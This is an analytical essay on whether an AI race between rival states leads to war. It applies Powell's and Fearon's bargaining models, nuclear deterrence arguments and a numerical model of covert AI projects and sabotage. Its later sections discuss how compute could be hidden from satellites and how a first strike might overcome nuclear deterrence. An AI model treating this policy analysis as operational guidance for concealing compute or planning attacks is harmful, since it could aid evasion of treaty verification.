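Powell uses the lottery to show that indivisibility cannot explain war by itself. Suppose the two equal states toss a fair coin, and the winner gets the whole prize. Each has an expected payoff of 0.5, compared with 0.4 from war. Both states therefore prefer the coin toss to fighting, even though the prize is still indivisible.

Drawing lots also works when the states are unequal. If A would win a war 80% of the time, the lots can give A an 80% chance of the prize. A war, however complicated, gives each side the prize with some probability and causes losses, so a draw with the same probabilities and no losses is better for both. This holds even for leaders who enjoy risk, because the draw is the same gamble without the losses. Powell's proof assumes that the governments agree on the odds. If they don't, they have a problem of private information.

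Higher stakes don't change the result. Suppose winning is worth 1 to each state and losing means its destruction, which its leaders value at −10. The coin toss is then worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−10) = −4.5, and war is still worse, at −4.6.

In the original example, the loser of the toss gets 0 if it accepts the result and 0.4 if it attacks, so it attacks. The winner expects this and has no reason to rely on the toss. Only a penalty of more than 0.4 for breaking the agreement would make the loser's promise to accept the result believable. When losing means destruction, the loser gets −10 by accepting and −4.6 by fighting, so the penalty would have to be more than 5.4. It is hard to think of a penalty that large for a state that already expects to be destroyed.

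Powell compares the draw to binding arbitration. Two companies in a contract dispute can save legal fees by letting an arbitrator decide, if their chances are about the same as in court. The saving disappears if the loser can ignore the decision or sue anyway. States have no court to enforce the result of a draw, so Powell concludes that an indivisible stake is a commitment problem. He therefore keeps only two of Fearon's three explanations, private information and commitment.

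A draw over recursion would decide which state goes ahead. The loser would have to stop its own project and leave the winner's alone, perhaps for years, while the winner approached dominance. A sharing deal fails because A's promise to share comes due when A is too strong for anyone to punish. The loser of a draw has to keep its promise while the two states are still close in strength, so the winner can still threaten to retaliate, but the loser also has a strong incentive to break its promise before the winner pulls ahead.

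### Prizes that politics makes indivisible

No government has proposed deciding who gets superintelligence by coin toss, because a president who lost the country's independence that way would struggle to justify it to voters. Powell's comparison covers who gets the prize and what fighting destroys, but people may also care how they lose it.

Stacie Goddard, a political scientist, takes such politics to be the source of indivisibility. In *Uncommon Ground* (2006), she argues that whether a territory seems indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims to it. Politicians choose justifications that win them support, but an argument that appeals to one group may leave the politicians who use it unable to accept the other side's claim as legitimate. She argues that Ulster's indivisibility was not inevitable and came from the way politicians competed for support over Irish self-rule.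 *Constructing Indivisibility* (2009) adds that rational-choice theories miss this by reducing indivisibility to mechanisms within bargaining. Indivisibility that people have created can still be an obstacle to a settlement.

Ron Hassner, who studies conflicts over holy places, thinks indivisibility has a deeper cause than rhetoric. He says on his page *holy places* that believers' experience of the sacred makes these sites indivisible, and that believers coexist only at minor ones, "where it matters the least." *Sacred Space Conflicts* (Kono 2017) lists Hassner's three conditions for indivisibility: dividing the site must reduce its value, the parties must have the same site in mind, and nothing else can replace it. Hassner rejects Fearon's appeal to domestic politics. He argues that if politicians had simply created the indivisibility, they should find it easier to undo, and outsiders could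 not predict which sites would cause trouble. He finds that divisions imposed by third parties have usually been unstable and short-lived.

Kono objects that anything with a physical location can be divided, whatever believers think. Leaders have also given up claims they had called permanent. Sosis's *Why Sacred Lands Are Not Indivisible* recounts that Israeli governments from 1972 onward declared Gaza eternally united with Israel. Israel transferred its governance to the Palestine Liberation Organization in 1993 and removed the remaining settlers in 2005. But Sosis also quotes the political scientist Monica Toft, who sees no reason to think a socially constructed indivisibility has different effects from a natural one unless people can easily undo the construction.

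The "race to superintelligence" fits some of Hassner's conditions for indivisibility better than others. If B's survival is at stake, nothing can replace it. Sharing a decisive advantage would also defeat its purpose, because the leader would no longer be dominant. It is less clear that the two governments agree on what they are competing for. One reader of Delaney's essay expects even superintelligence to look mostly like a harmless commercial product, with military uses that spread gradually, as computers did. A government that saw it this way would be competing for sales in a market that rivals can share.

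The word "race" suggests one finishing line and one winner, and Hendrycks and colleagues write of several "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* rejects pursuing a decisive advantage as a strategy, but reports that some important decision-makers take it seriously. If politicians told voters that coming second meant subjugation, they would find it hard to defend a treaty that left the two countries level. This would resemble what Goddard describes in Ulster. But her theory is about what leaders say when they compete for support, and strategy papers are only weak evidence of that.

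Unlike a holy site, superintelligence might be indivisible because of what it can do. If sole possession brings complete domination, a change of rhetoric won't make it safe for a rival. If it doesn't, talk of a race could still produce deadlock, because each government would refuse to share an advantage that neither could have.

### Wealth, access and power

"Winning" at AI could mean gaining the economic benefits, access to the best systems, or power over other states. The winner-take-all argument treats these as one prize, but a deal could set separate terms for each.

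The economic benefits are easy to divide. A could give B any percentage of the extra income, in money or goods. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests that sharing AI resources and technologies could persuade states behind in AI development to join an agreement. There are precedents for such trades. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points to the Nagoya Protocol, which one can read as offering poorer countries a share of benefits in exchange for their genetic resources.

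A harder case is a state that values survival above any payment it could realistically get. Suppose B's leaders value all the economic benefits at 1 and their country's survival at 100. A offers them all the benefits, but they think there is a 2% chance that A, once dominant, would destroy their country. The offer is worth 1 − (0.02 × 100) = −1 to them, so they would rather A did not go ahead. Doubling the payment would only raise the offer's value to zero.

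B can survive without A having to give up its own survival, so they are not competing for an indivisible stake. A might be quite happy to leave B alone, so the obstacle is again that B can't rely on A's promise.

Access to the systems can also be divided, since A can decide how many users B may have, which models they can use and for what purposes. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* considers two ways a joint project among allies could provide access. Users could send requests to a model on the project's own computers, or the project could transfer the model to a licensed organisation in each participating state to run there.

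Access to a model that runs on someone else's computers can end overnight. In June 2026 the US government ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. TimesLIVE's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) reports that the company disabled both models for all customers to comply, and said it was working to restore them. According to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026), the order covered Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. A rival would be unlikely to get better treatment than these allies.

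Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump has cut off access to the world's best AI model* suggests that the administration may have been targeting Anthropic rather than the foreigners who lost access. If so, A's promise of access would be even less reliable, because B would have to worry about A's domestic quarrels as well as its intentions toward B.

Even a small risk of losing access greatly reduces its value. Suppose access is worth 0.3 a year to B and δ is again 0.9. Permanent access is then worth 3 in total, as much as B could expect from war in the jump case. If there is a 10% chance each year that A cuts B off permanently, the total falls to about 1.6. A would have to offer almost twice as much access to make up for the risk.

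Handing over a copy of the model would remove most of this risk, since A could not easily take it back. But during recursion the copy would soon fall far behind A's own systems. To keep B close, A would have to keep sending new versions, and it could stop at any time. A copy good enough for B to continue the research alone would give B a share of A's power, which is much more than access.

The winner-take-all argument is strongest for power itself. Two states cannot each dominate the other, and a joint project would only postpone the question of who controls it. Still, parity would protect B from domination by A, so it is misleading to say that half a decisive advantage is worth nothing.

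A lead can also be valuable without being decisive. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish a strategic monopoly from "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue its adversaries in many ways, such as with cyberweapons or advanced drones, but could not escape nuclear retaliation. The two states could in principle bargain over the size of A's lead, as long as it stays below the level at which B's deterrent stops working.

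In the hardest version, any lead quickly becomes decisive, so the only possible outcomes are parity, dominance by A and dominance by B. If the two are equally strong, parity gives each 0.5 and both prefer it to war. But if A would win a war with a probability of 0.8, A can expect 0.7 from fighting and B can expect 0.1. A would then rather fight than accept parity, which gives it only 0.5, and either side would rather fight than accept the other's dominance, which leaves it with 0, so none of the three outcomes is acceptable to both.

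Fearon's side payments can fill this gap. If B accepts parity and gives A goods or concessions worth 0.3, A gets 0.8 and B gets 0.2, which both prefer to war. A state that values its survival above any payment should be especially willing to pay for parity. But the deal works only if A stays at parity after B has paid, and B has some way to know that A is doing so.

Unlike the territory in most territorial disputes, the prize in recursion does not exist until someone builds it, so both states also have the option of leaving it unbuilt. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* describes a disagreement over whether the obstacle to this is a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so neither pauses. In a trust dilemma, each prefers that both pause, and races only if it expects the other to race. Some writers see the AI race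 as a trust dilemma because racing makes both great-power conflict and loss of control more likely. If they are right, the two governments need to convince each other that neither is secretly pursuing a decisive advantage, rather than find a way to divide one.

### What remains of the indivisibility claim

Under Powell's result, indivisibility can make a settlement depend on a promise even when the balance of power stays the same. Suppose two equal states split a divisible prize in half. Each has 0.5 and would get 0.4 by attacking, so neither has a reason to attack. If they instead draw lots for an indivisible prize, the loser has 0 and would get 0.4 by attacking, so the settlement holds only if the loser keeps its promise to accept the result.

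So indivisibility is a separate source of commitment problems, though not a separate cause of war. It would stop mattering if someone could enforce the draw. For recursion, it should matter least between states of similar strength, because parity gives each more than war would, provided each could catch the other breaking away in time to respond. It should matter most when one state is well ahead and any further lead would be decisive. States can divide wealth and access as finely as they like, so B's only difficulty there is trusting A to keep paying or to leave the systems switched on.

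The political obstacle could remain even if a perfect enforcer solved the commitment problem, because leaders who had promised their voters victory might still refuse a draw or parity. Goddard's account of Ulster suggests that leaders could create this obstacle without meaning to.

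## How much power recursion would shift, in fact and in rivals' eyes

In the jump case, A's chance of winning a war rose from 0.5 to 0.95 simply because the example assumed it would. Real leaders would have to estimate the rise. For recursion to give A a decisive advantage over a nuclear power, four things would need to happen:

1. AI systems make research much faster.
2. A's lead lasts long enough for A to use it.
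3. A turns its better AI into weapons that its forces can field.
4. Those weapons overcome the rival's nuclear deterrent.

If each step had an 80% chance once the steps before it had happened, the chance of all four would be only about 41%.

Delaney's estimate that a decisive advantage is more than 50% likely assumes that a country has already developed superintelligence alone, so it leaves out the earlier steps. Delaney names three ways such a country might become dominant: its economy could outgrow the rest of the world's, it could invent "wonder weapons", or it could destroy its rivals' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. The reader who put the chance below 10% made the same assumption. That reader thinks almost none of the military capabilities people imagine for superintelligence would reliably prevent nuclear retaliation, that drone swarms have potential defences, and that outdoing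 the best human hackers would be very hard. The two could agree about how soon superintelligence will arrive and still disagree, as they do here, about what it could do in a war.

### Whether automation speeds up research

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. IFP, an American think tank, reviewed the evidence behind their letter and reports that leaders at OpenAI and Anthropic expect to fully automate AI research by 2028. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, made a simple forecast in which AI does more than 99% of AI research tasks by 2032.

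IFP divides the work into engineering (writing the code that runs an experiment) and research taste (judging which experiments are worth running). The evidence is stronger for engineering. Anthropic found that its models were clearly better than people at speeding up the training of an AI model when both had the same amount of time. The evidence on taste comes from a test in which Anthropic gave its models an open problem in AI safety and had them propose and test hypotheses. The models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers improved it by 23% over a similar period of five to seven days. Two people is a very small comparison group, and Anthropic sells the models it was testing.

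It is less clear that automation has made AI improve faster. Anthropic's benchmarks suggest that its recent Mythos models started a new, higher trend. As of August 2026, Epoch AI, an independent research group, had found no recent speed-up in its own benchmarks. IFP acknowledges that even full automation might only maintain the current rate of progress.

Automation can speed up research less than expected because the slowest remaining step sets the pace. If AI systems did nine-tenths of research work instantly, but the last tenth, such as waiting for experiments to finish, took as long as before, research would go at most ten times faster. IFP mentions that developers could also run short of data, or that AI could keep improving in fields where a computer can check the answer, such as mathematics, without getting much better at messier tasks. This last possibility matters for the balance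 of power because planning a war is one of those messier tasks.

### How long a lead would last

A six-month lead is only useful if A can do something decisive in six months. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that any major power will be far enough ahead for that. In their essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they cite DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models competed with Western ones on major benchmarks despite American export controls. They also expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible, because private companies lead the field and have commercial reasons to publicise them.

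Miles Brundage, in the same collection, thinks American companies are far from ready to stop a sophisticated state from stealing their technology. He therefore expects other states to stay close behind, limited by a shortage of computing power to adapt and run the AI they steal.

Recursion could make a short lead matter much more. Suppose A begins recursion six months before B, and its research then runs ten times as fast. By the time B begins, A has made progress that would have taken five years at the old rate. B is still six months behind on the calendar, but the gap between the two countries' systems is ten times as large as it was. B could close that gap by stealing A's newest model, though it might not have enough chips to keep up afterwards.

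The speed of recursion also affects whether B can react. Delaney points out that China might not notice a very fast recursion in time, while a very slow one might never give the United States a decisive advantage. He thinks China could respond to a recursion that takes months or years. B is therefore most likely to attack when recursion is fast enough to frighten it but still leaves it time to act.

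### From better AI to usable weapons

Fearon, whose 1995 paper supplied the bargaining model, discusses the military effects of AGI in the same collection, using the term for everything from today's models to superintelligence. His first doubt is about production. Even if an AI system designed a brilliant drone swarm, someone would have to build factories for it, and the armed forces would have to reorganise to use it. Both tasks involve thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and know things they don't share, and more intelligence does not remove those disagreements. Fearon suspects that the most important military gains will go to whichever country uses AI to make its defence industry far more efficient, and he thinks this depends more on a country's government and society than on its AI.

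Opponents also adapt to new weapons. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, describes how both sides in Ukraine have answered drones with jamming and netting. Modern firepower also destroys equipment quickly, so an army that relied on advanced AI would need constant replacements and would be limited by how fast its factories could make them. Better planning has limits too. Germany's defeat of France in 1940 depended on French and British generals being slow to see where the main attack was coming from. If they had moved their forces to the Ardennes sooner, they could have encircled the attackers. AGI might have found Germany the best available plan, but that plan could still have failed.

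In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) expects a much larger military effect, because he thinks AI could cut the cost of developing and manufacturing military hardware tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics. As evidence he uses the accounts of two American launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28–48% of their money on research and development, 21–22% on administration and sales, and 31–51% on producing and delivering what they sell.

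If AI made all the research, administration and sales work free, the companies would still have 31–51% of their present costs, so costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Pimpale's tenfold cut would also require production costs to fall by about 70–80%. He has some reasons to expect large savings there. A star tracker, which a satellite uses to work out which way it is facing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand, because the price covers testing and design for a small number of units. Defence contractors also pay for extra paperwork and for staff with security clearances, and AI could replace much of both.

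### Whether nuclear deterrence would survive

*The Manhattan Trap* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote that superintelligence "will give a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". *The Manhattan Trap* adds that for this to be true, superintelligence would have to undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten retaliation credibly, which is a demanding condition. That ability depends on a secure second strike, the capability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing any first strike. Hendrycks and colleagues think AI could produce superweapons that could threaten that capability.

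Fearon thinks this is very unlikely. He follows Thomas Schelling, who argued that nuclear weapons changed international politics because a country can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and 7% of America's, and its economy is tiny. Before nuclear weapons, a country like that would have been almost helpless against a determined major power unless it was allied with another. Now its weapons protect it from invasion, and the United States, with a far larger arsenal, has not been able to make it give them up. AGI could make A's economy many times the size of B's without removing the protection B gets from nuclear weapons.

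To escape B's deterrent, A would need either a first strike that destroyed B's nuclear forces or a nearly perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of warheads almost simultaneously. Suppose B has 100 such targets and A has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If these chances are independent, A has about a 37% chance of destroying them all. To raise that to 95%, A would need about a 99.95% chance of destroying each target.

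A also couldn't know whether its figure of 99% was right. No country can rehearse a real attack on another's nuclear forces, so A would have to rely on simulations, and Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether an AI system's simulations were accurate or badly misleading. B could make A's problem harder with decoys. Fearon draws on Edward Geist's *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), which argues that combining data from all the sensors an attacker would need may be too hard for any computer when the enemy is trying to fool the sensors. B could also choose where to send its launchers by tossing a coin. No amount of intelligence would let A predict the result, because A would lack the physical information it needed.

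A could also try to disarm B with cyberattacks, but B can keep its nuclear command systems off outside networks and send orders using printed tables of random codes. Fearon adds that an attack on communications would disable B's weapons only temporarily. A would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow B's government before B recovered.

Missile defence has a different weakness, because B does not have to use missiles. It could smuggle small bombs into A's cities along the routes drug traffickers use, or leave them on the seabed. Russia, worried about American missile defences, has been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range. If AI made it easy to find submarines in the ocean, a country could put its submarines in its own large lakes, such as Lake Baikal or Lake Superior, where an enemy's anti-submarine forces could not reach them.

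Fearon admits one exception, which is that he is not sure what anyone could do about AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders. But he thinks it is pointless to plan around every power that the laws of physics allow. If AI could do anything, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere. Racing to build it first would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it.

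Two policy analysts argue in *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (80,000 Hours, 2026) that even a 95% effective first strike would not free a country from the threat of retaliation. If B had 400 warheads, 20 would survive, enough to destroy many of A's largest cities. They also point to the United States' restraint when it was the only country with nuclear weapons.

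### Crises as auctions

Nuclear deterrence does not prevent every conflict. Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, in which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction. Each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, and the side willing to accept more risk wins. How much each side cares about the issue therefore matters at least as much as the strength of its army.

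Suppose A would gain 1 by winning a dispute, while B would lose 10 by giving in because its independence is at stake. A nuclear war would cost each of them 20. A should press its demand only while the risk of war is below about 5%, because above that the expected cost outweighs the expected gain. B should hold out until the risk reaches 50%. A's larger economy and better drones don't affect either threshold.

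This changes the result of the jump case, where B attacked because it could not rely on A's promise of 0.22 of the benefit in every later year. If B's nuclear weapons can protect at least that much, B does not need the promise. They can protect its territory and government, though not its export markets or its influence over other countries. If territory and government account for at least 0.22 of the value B's leaders place on everything in dispute, they have no reason to attack. So if Fearon is right about second strikes, nuclear weapons solve much of the commitment problem that his earlier paper described.

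### The case that a window could open

Pimpale agrees that nuclear deterrence has been robust, but he thinks it has depended on cost rather than physics. He compares what one side pays for each additional weapon with what the other side pays to neutralise it. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender goes broke first. A large lead in AI could reverse this ratio by lowering A's costs while B's stayed the same. In his example, A's interceptors would then cost $100,000 each.

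That example assumes a hundredfold fall in cost. The tenfold fall he forecasts would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same as the missile. A's richer economy might still let it win a spending contest at equal prices, but its advantage would be much smaller than in his example.

Pimpale is more specific than most about what A could build. Radar satellites could spot the wakes of moving submarines in some conditions, and satellites carrying lasers could detect even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow them. The radar satellites could also find mobile launchers. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would target missiles that survived the first strike. More accurate missiles would let A use smaller warheads. Pimpale thinks this could reduce the deaths from a first strike from millions to tens of thousands and so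 weaken the moral restraint on ordering one.

B could respond with more silos and submarines, or with the decoys and smuggled bombs that Fearon describes. The strongest reply to Fearon is that B might not have time. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* considers a hypothetical in which the United States had built a finished intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarines. American leaders would have been tempted to strike before Soviet forces became harder to destroy, and Soviet leaders would have been tempted to strike first. The paper argues that rivals have kept their deterrents safe so far only because military technology advanced slowly, and that automated weapons research could end this. According to Rodriguez, who interviewed them, Winter-Levy and Lalwani also accept that very fast progress could open "windows of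 vulnerability".

Still, A would have to put a great deal of hardware into orbit and under the sea before it could use such a window, and B would see much of it arriving. Interceptors would not stop a bomb already in one of A's ports. A also could not test the whole system before relying on it to protect its cities. These difficulties make a disarming strike by a state with a lead in AI seem unlikely, though they depend on B noticing and responding quickly.

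Fearon concedes that the response could be dangerous. If AGI weakened second strikes as they are currently organised, states would build more weapons and put them in riskier places to restore their ability to retaliate. He thinks few leaders would calmly plan a first strike. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike, which is the logic of preemptive attack.

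He also accepts that AI could shift conventional power in the short run. Better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. A country that could find every cyber intrusion in its systems while disabling its enemy's communications might also gain a large temporary advantage. But he expects AI to help defenders more in the long run, because an attacker has to expose itself by crossing open ground. The likely gains are in places that matter less to a nuclear power than its survival, so they would reduce B's expected share of the benefit, but not to zero.

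Pimpale thinks B could close the gap by sabotaging A's AI projects, but only early on, because once A had a large enough lead it would already have trained the systems it needed. A's interceptors and satellites might come ten years later. B's leaders would therefore have to decide whether to attack based on a forecast, long before they could see whether A could threaten their nuclear forces.

### Beliefs about the shift

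In the model, p2 is A's chance of winning after its rise, but B has to act on its own estimate of that chance. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist, emphasises in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues that whether states attack each other's AI projects depends less on what AGI can do than on what leaders expect it to do. B might attack to prevent a disarming first strike even if such a strike were technically impossible. Weisiger similarly concludes that military AI will destabilise politics only if leaders believe exaggerated claims about its immediate effects.

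Even A could be unable to correct B's mistake. If A's leaders knew that recursion would bring them no decisive advantage, they would want to say so, but they would also want to say so if they expected to dominate the world. Mueller advises the leading country not to oversell AGI's military potential when its rival is insecure. He admits that the US government has relatively little say in how AGI is described, since companies can attract investment by making the technology sound as powerful as possible. According to *The Manhattan Trap*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and Fearon's arguments would do little to reassure a Chinese official who read that.

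Such beliefs can do damage without causing an attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, attribute an all-out race to the expectation that the first state to reach AGI will gain an overwhelming and lasting lead. Pimpale expects countries that doubt their deterrents to build more weapons and to rely more on launching missiles as soon as sensors indicate an attack. Horowitz (2026) thinks that the less confident a nuclear power is in its second-strike capability, the more likely it is to adopt AI in ways that could let a conflict escalate at machine speed.

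### Whether clarity would help

Sarah Kreps, in the opening essay of the collection, argues that the most dangerous time is the period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how far anyone else has got. She notes that the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other between 1945 and 1962 and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She concludes that fast development could be safer than slow, provided governments can see roughly what others are doing from published tests, energy use and the size of their computing clusters. Once AGI exists, she thinks it could help leaders predict how an opponent would interpret a blockade or sanctions.

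Like inspections, such clarity should help if B's problem is private information, but could make a commitment problem worse. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* warns that the prospect of one side becoming confident of victory could provoke an extreme response from the other, potentially including the use of nuclear weapons.

Learning the truth makes peace more likely when leaders are more frightened than the facts justify, but it can make war more likely when they are complacent. The jump case shows both effects. Attacking is worthwhile for B only if it thinks the jump is more than about 26% likely. If B's leaders put the chance at 20%, they wait. If they then learn for certain whether the jump is coming, there is a 20% chance that it is and that they attack, so the risk of war rises from zero to 20%. If they had started at 40%, they would have attacked at once, and learning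 the truth first would have cut the risk from 100% to 40%.

Kreps's argument also depends on what governments would learn. Clear evidence that A could not disarm B would calm B's leaders, but a published test score measures how well a model answers questions and provides little evidence about whether A could find B's submarines. Brundage, in the same collection, disagrees with her about speed. He expects companies and governments in a fast race to neglect safety and security, and he thinks the pace of change alone makes international crises likely.

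### What leaders seem to believe

The public evidence about what Chinese and American leaders expect is thin, and much of it comes from outside analysts.

Delaney says that influential people in China appear more sceptical than Americans that large language models will lead to superintelligence. If they are sceptical because they expect a different technology to succeed, they could be taken by surprise. He estimates a 70% chance that China will expect near-total disempowerment, partly because he expects this scepticism to fade as AI becomes more capable. He also notes that good spies could tell China what American companies are building without telling it what the consequences would be. The reader who doubted his estimate of a decisive advantage expects governments to doubt it too, and thinks they would see a rival's superintelligence as nowhere near justifying an attack.

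Mueller raises the possibility that China is content to let the United States get to AGI first. As a "fast follower", it would copy or steal American advances and try to use them more effectively. Its leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. This strategy would give China a good reason not to attack American laboratories, since it would be destroying the research it hoped to acquire. The strategy makes sense only as long as China expects to stay close behind. If its leaders came to believe that recursion would turn a six-month delay into a five-year gap, they would have to reconsider it.

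American policy is mixed evidence of how much power the government expects the best AI to confer. The Trump administration called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, which suggests that it saw a contest with a finish line. But as Kreps points out, the plan also endorsed open-weight models, which anyone, including people in China, can download and run. A government that expected sole possession of the best AI to decide the balance of power would be unlikely to encourage companies to give it away. The June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Anthropic's two best models fits that expectation better, although the administration may have had domestic reasons for it.

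MAIM's supporters do not claim that leaders already share their view. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, which sets out their case, predicts that threatened sabotage will become normal "as nations wake up to this possibility". Leaders who now doubt that recursion would give anyone a decisive advantage could change their minds quickly after a dramatic demonstration. Delaney compares this to the idea of keeping the peace by threatening mutual destruction, which would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

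## When the threat of attack deters a hidden project

If B's leaders believed that recursion would let A dominate them, they might attack. But because A's leaders choose whether to pursue recursion, the threat of attack could prevent the shift in power, as long as A's leaders think that B would find out in time.

### Debs and Monteiro's model

In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out that most large, rapid shifts in power come from military investments rather than economic growth. In their model, one state decides whether to grow stronger, and the other has to guess what it decided.

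1. A decides whether to pay for an investment that will make it stronger later.
2. B receives a signal about A's decision. The signal is imperfect, so B may see nothing even though A has invested.
3. B either attacks or offers A a share of whatever they are disputing.
4. If B has not attacked, any investment pays off, and the two bargain again with A in a stronger position.

The result depends on how much power the investment would shift and how easily B can see it.

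If the shift is small compared with the cost of war, B's threat to attack is not credible. In the earlier example of a small step, A's chance of winning rises only from 0.5 to 0.55, so B does better to accept the loss than to fight. A knows this, so it invests if the extra share is worth the expense. B then concedes a little more, and there is no war.

If the shift is large and B is sure to see the investment, B would attack to stop it. A knows this and does not invest, so B never has to attack.

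If the shift is large but hard to see, A may be tempted to invest in secret and present B with a finished result. B knows that A is tempted, so it may attack without conclusive evidence. Some of these attacks will hit a state that has not invested.

In Fearon's model, a larger shift in power makes war more likely. Here, it makes B's threat more believable, so it can make peace more secure if B can see the project. The prospect of a decisive strategic advantage would then help MAIM work, but it becomes dangerous when A can pursue the advantage in secret.

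### A numerical example

The following example shows how secrecy can lead to war. It leaves out the bargaining, and its numbers are made up rather than taken from Debs and Monteiro.

- A gains 10 if it completes recursion. Trying costs it 1, and an attack by B costs it 5.
- B loses 10 if A completes recursion. Attacking costs B 4 and always stops the project.
- If A does not try and B does not attack, both get 0.

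Let t be the chance that B detects the project in time. If B detects it, B attacks, because losing 4 is better than losing 10. Suppose for now that B attacks only when it has evidence. By going ahead, A can then expect

10(1 − t) − 5t − 1 = 9 − 15t

This falls to zero when t is 0.6, so a 60% chance of detection is enough to deter A completely, even though A's project would go undetected 40% of the time.

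Now suppose that B has only a 30% chance of detecting the project. Going ahead would be worth 9 − 4.5 = 4.5 to A, so A would do it. But B can work this out too, and would attack even if it saw nothing. If B were certain to attack, A would hold back, because it would only lose 1 by trying. But B would then have no reason to attack, so no pair of fixed choices is stable.

The only equilibrium is a mixed one, in which each side acts unpredictably, with odds that leave the other side indifferent between its options. Let a be the chance that B attacks when it has seen nothing. If A goes ahead, it can expect

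−1 − (0.3 × 5) + 0.7 × [10(1 − a) − 5a] = 4.5 − 10.5a

If A holds back, its expected payoff is −5a, because B may attack it anyway. A's two options have equal expected payoffs when 4.5 = 5.5a, so a is about 0.82.

Now let x be the chance that A goes ahead. When B sees nothing, it should put the chance that A is recursing at

0.7x / (0.7x + 1 − x) = 0.7x / (1 − 0.3x)

B loses 4 if it attacks and, on average, 10 times this chance if it waits, so it is indifferent when the chance is 0.4. Setting 0.7x = 0.4(1 − 0.3x) gives 0.82x = 0.4, so x is about 0.49.

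In this equilibrium, A recurses about 49% of the time. When B sees nothing, it attacks about 82% of the time, and 60% of those attacks hit a state that was not recursing. B's leaders know that the target is probably innocent, but for them a 40% chance of losing 10 is as bad as the certain loss of 4 from attacking.

The same method gives the results for other chances of detection.

| Chance of detecting a project | A goes ahead | B attacks if it sees nothing | B attacks, with or without evidence |
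|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40% | 90% | 90% |
| 30% | 49% | 82% | 84% |
| 50% | 57% | 60% | 71% |
| 60% or more | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When better spying raises detection from 30% to 50%, A goes ahead more often, because B becomes less willing to attack on suspicion alone. Attacks become only a little rarer until detection reaches 60%, when they stop. Real governments don't know each other's payoffs this precisely, so the change would be less abrupt, but modest improvements in intelligence could still achieve less than their funders expect.

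Secrecy also hurts A. At 30% detection, the expected payoffs are about −4.1 for A and −4 for B, whereas both would get 0 if B could detect recursion well enough. A's leaders would therefore gain by convincing B that they are not recursing.

Attacks on innocent targets are more common when sabotage takes less from the attacker's payoff. If attacking took only 2 from B's payoff, B would be indifferent between attacking and not attacking when the chance that A was recursing was 20%, so 80% of attacks without evidence would hit a state that was not recursing.

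### What a rival can see

The large data centres that train advanced AI are hard to hide because their cooling equipment sets them apart from other buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites can reliably find facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones.

Finding the chips is harder than finding the biggest buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten cite counts by Epoch AI, which identified facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so a government with spies should do better. Epoch AI also traced 15.7 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China, and the rest belong to smaller companies and unknown owners.

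*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests watching power supplies as well, because 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW. This too will get harder. According to the same paper, the computation chips perform per watt increases by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, the power needed for the same work would fall to about 12 MW in five years, close to the limit of what satellites can reliably find. A state might also generate the power covertly, since the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

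*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could in principle hide a large data centre completely under the sea. But large training runs need a lot of hands-on maintenance, which is very difficult underwater, and satellites monitoring cable-laying ships and fabrication yards would probably detect the construction.

Even if B found every data centre, it would not know whether A was recursing, because A could use the same building to answer customers' questions or to run thousands of AI researchers.

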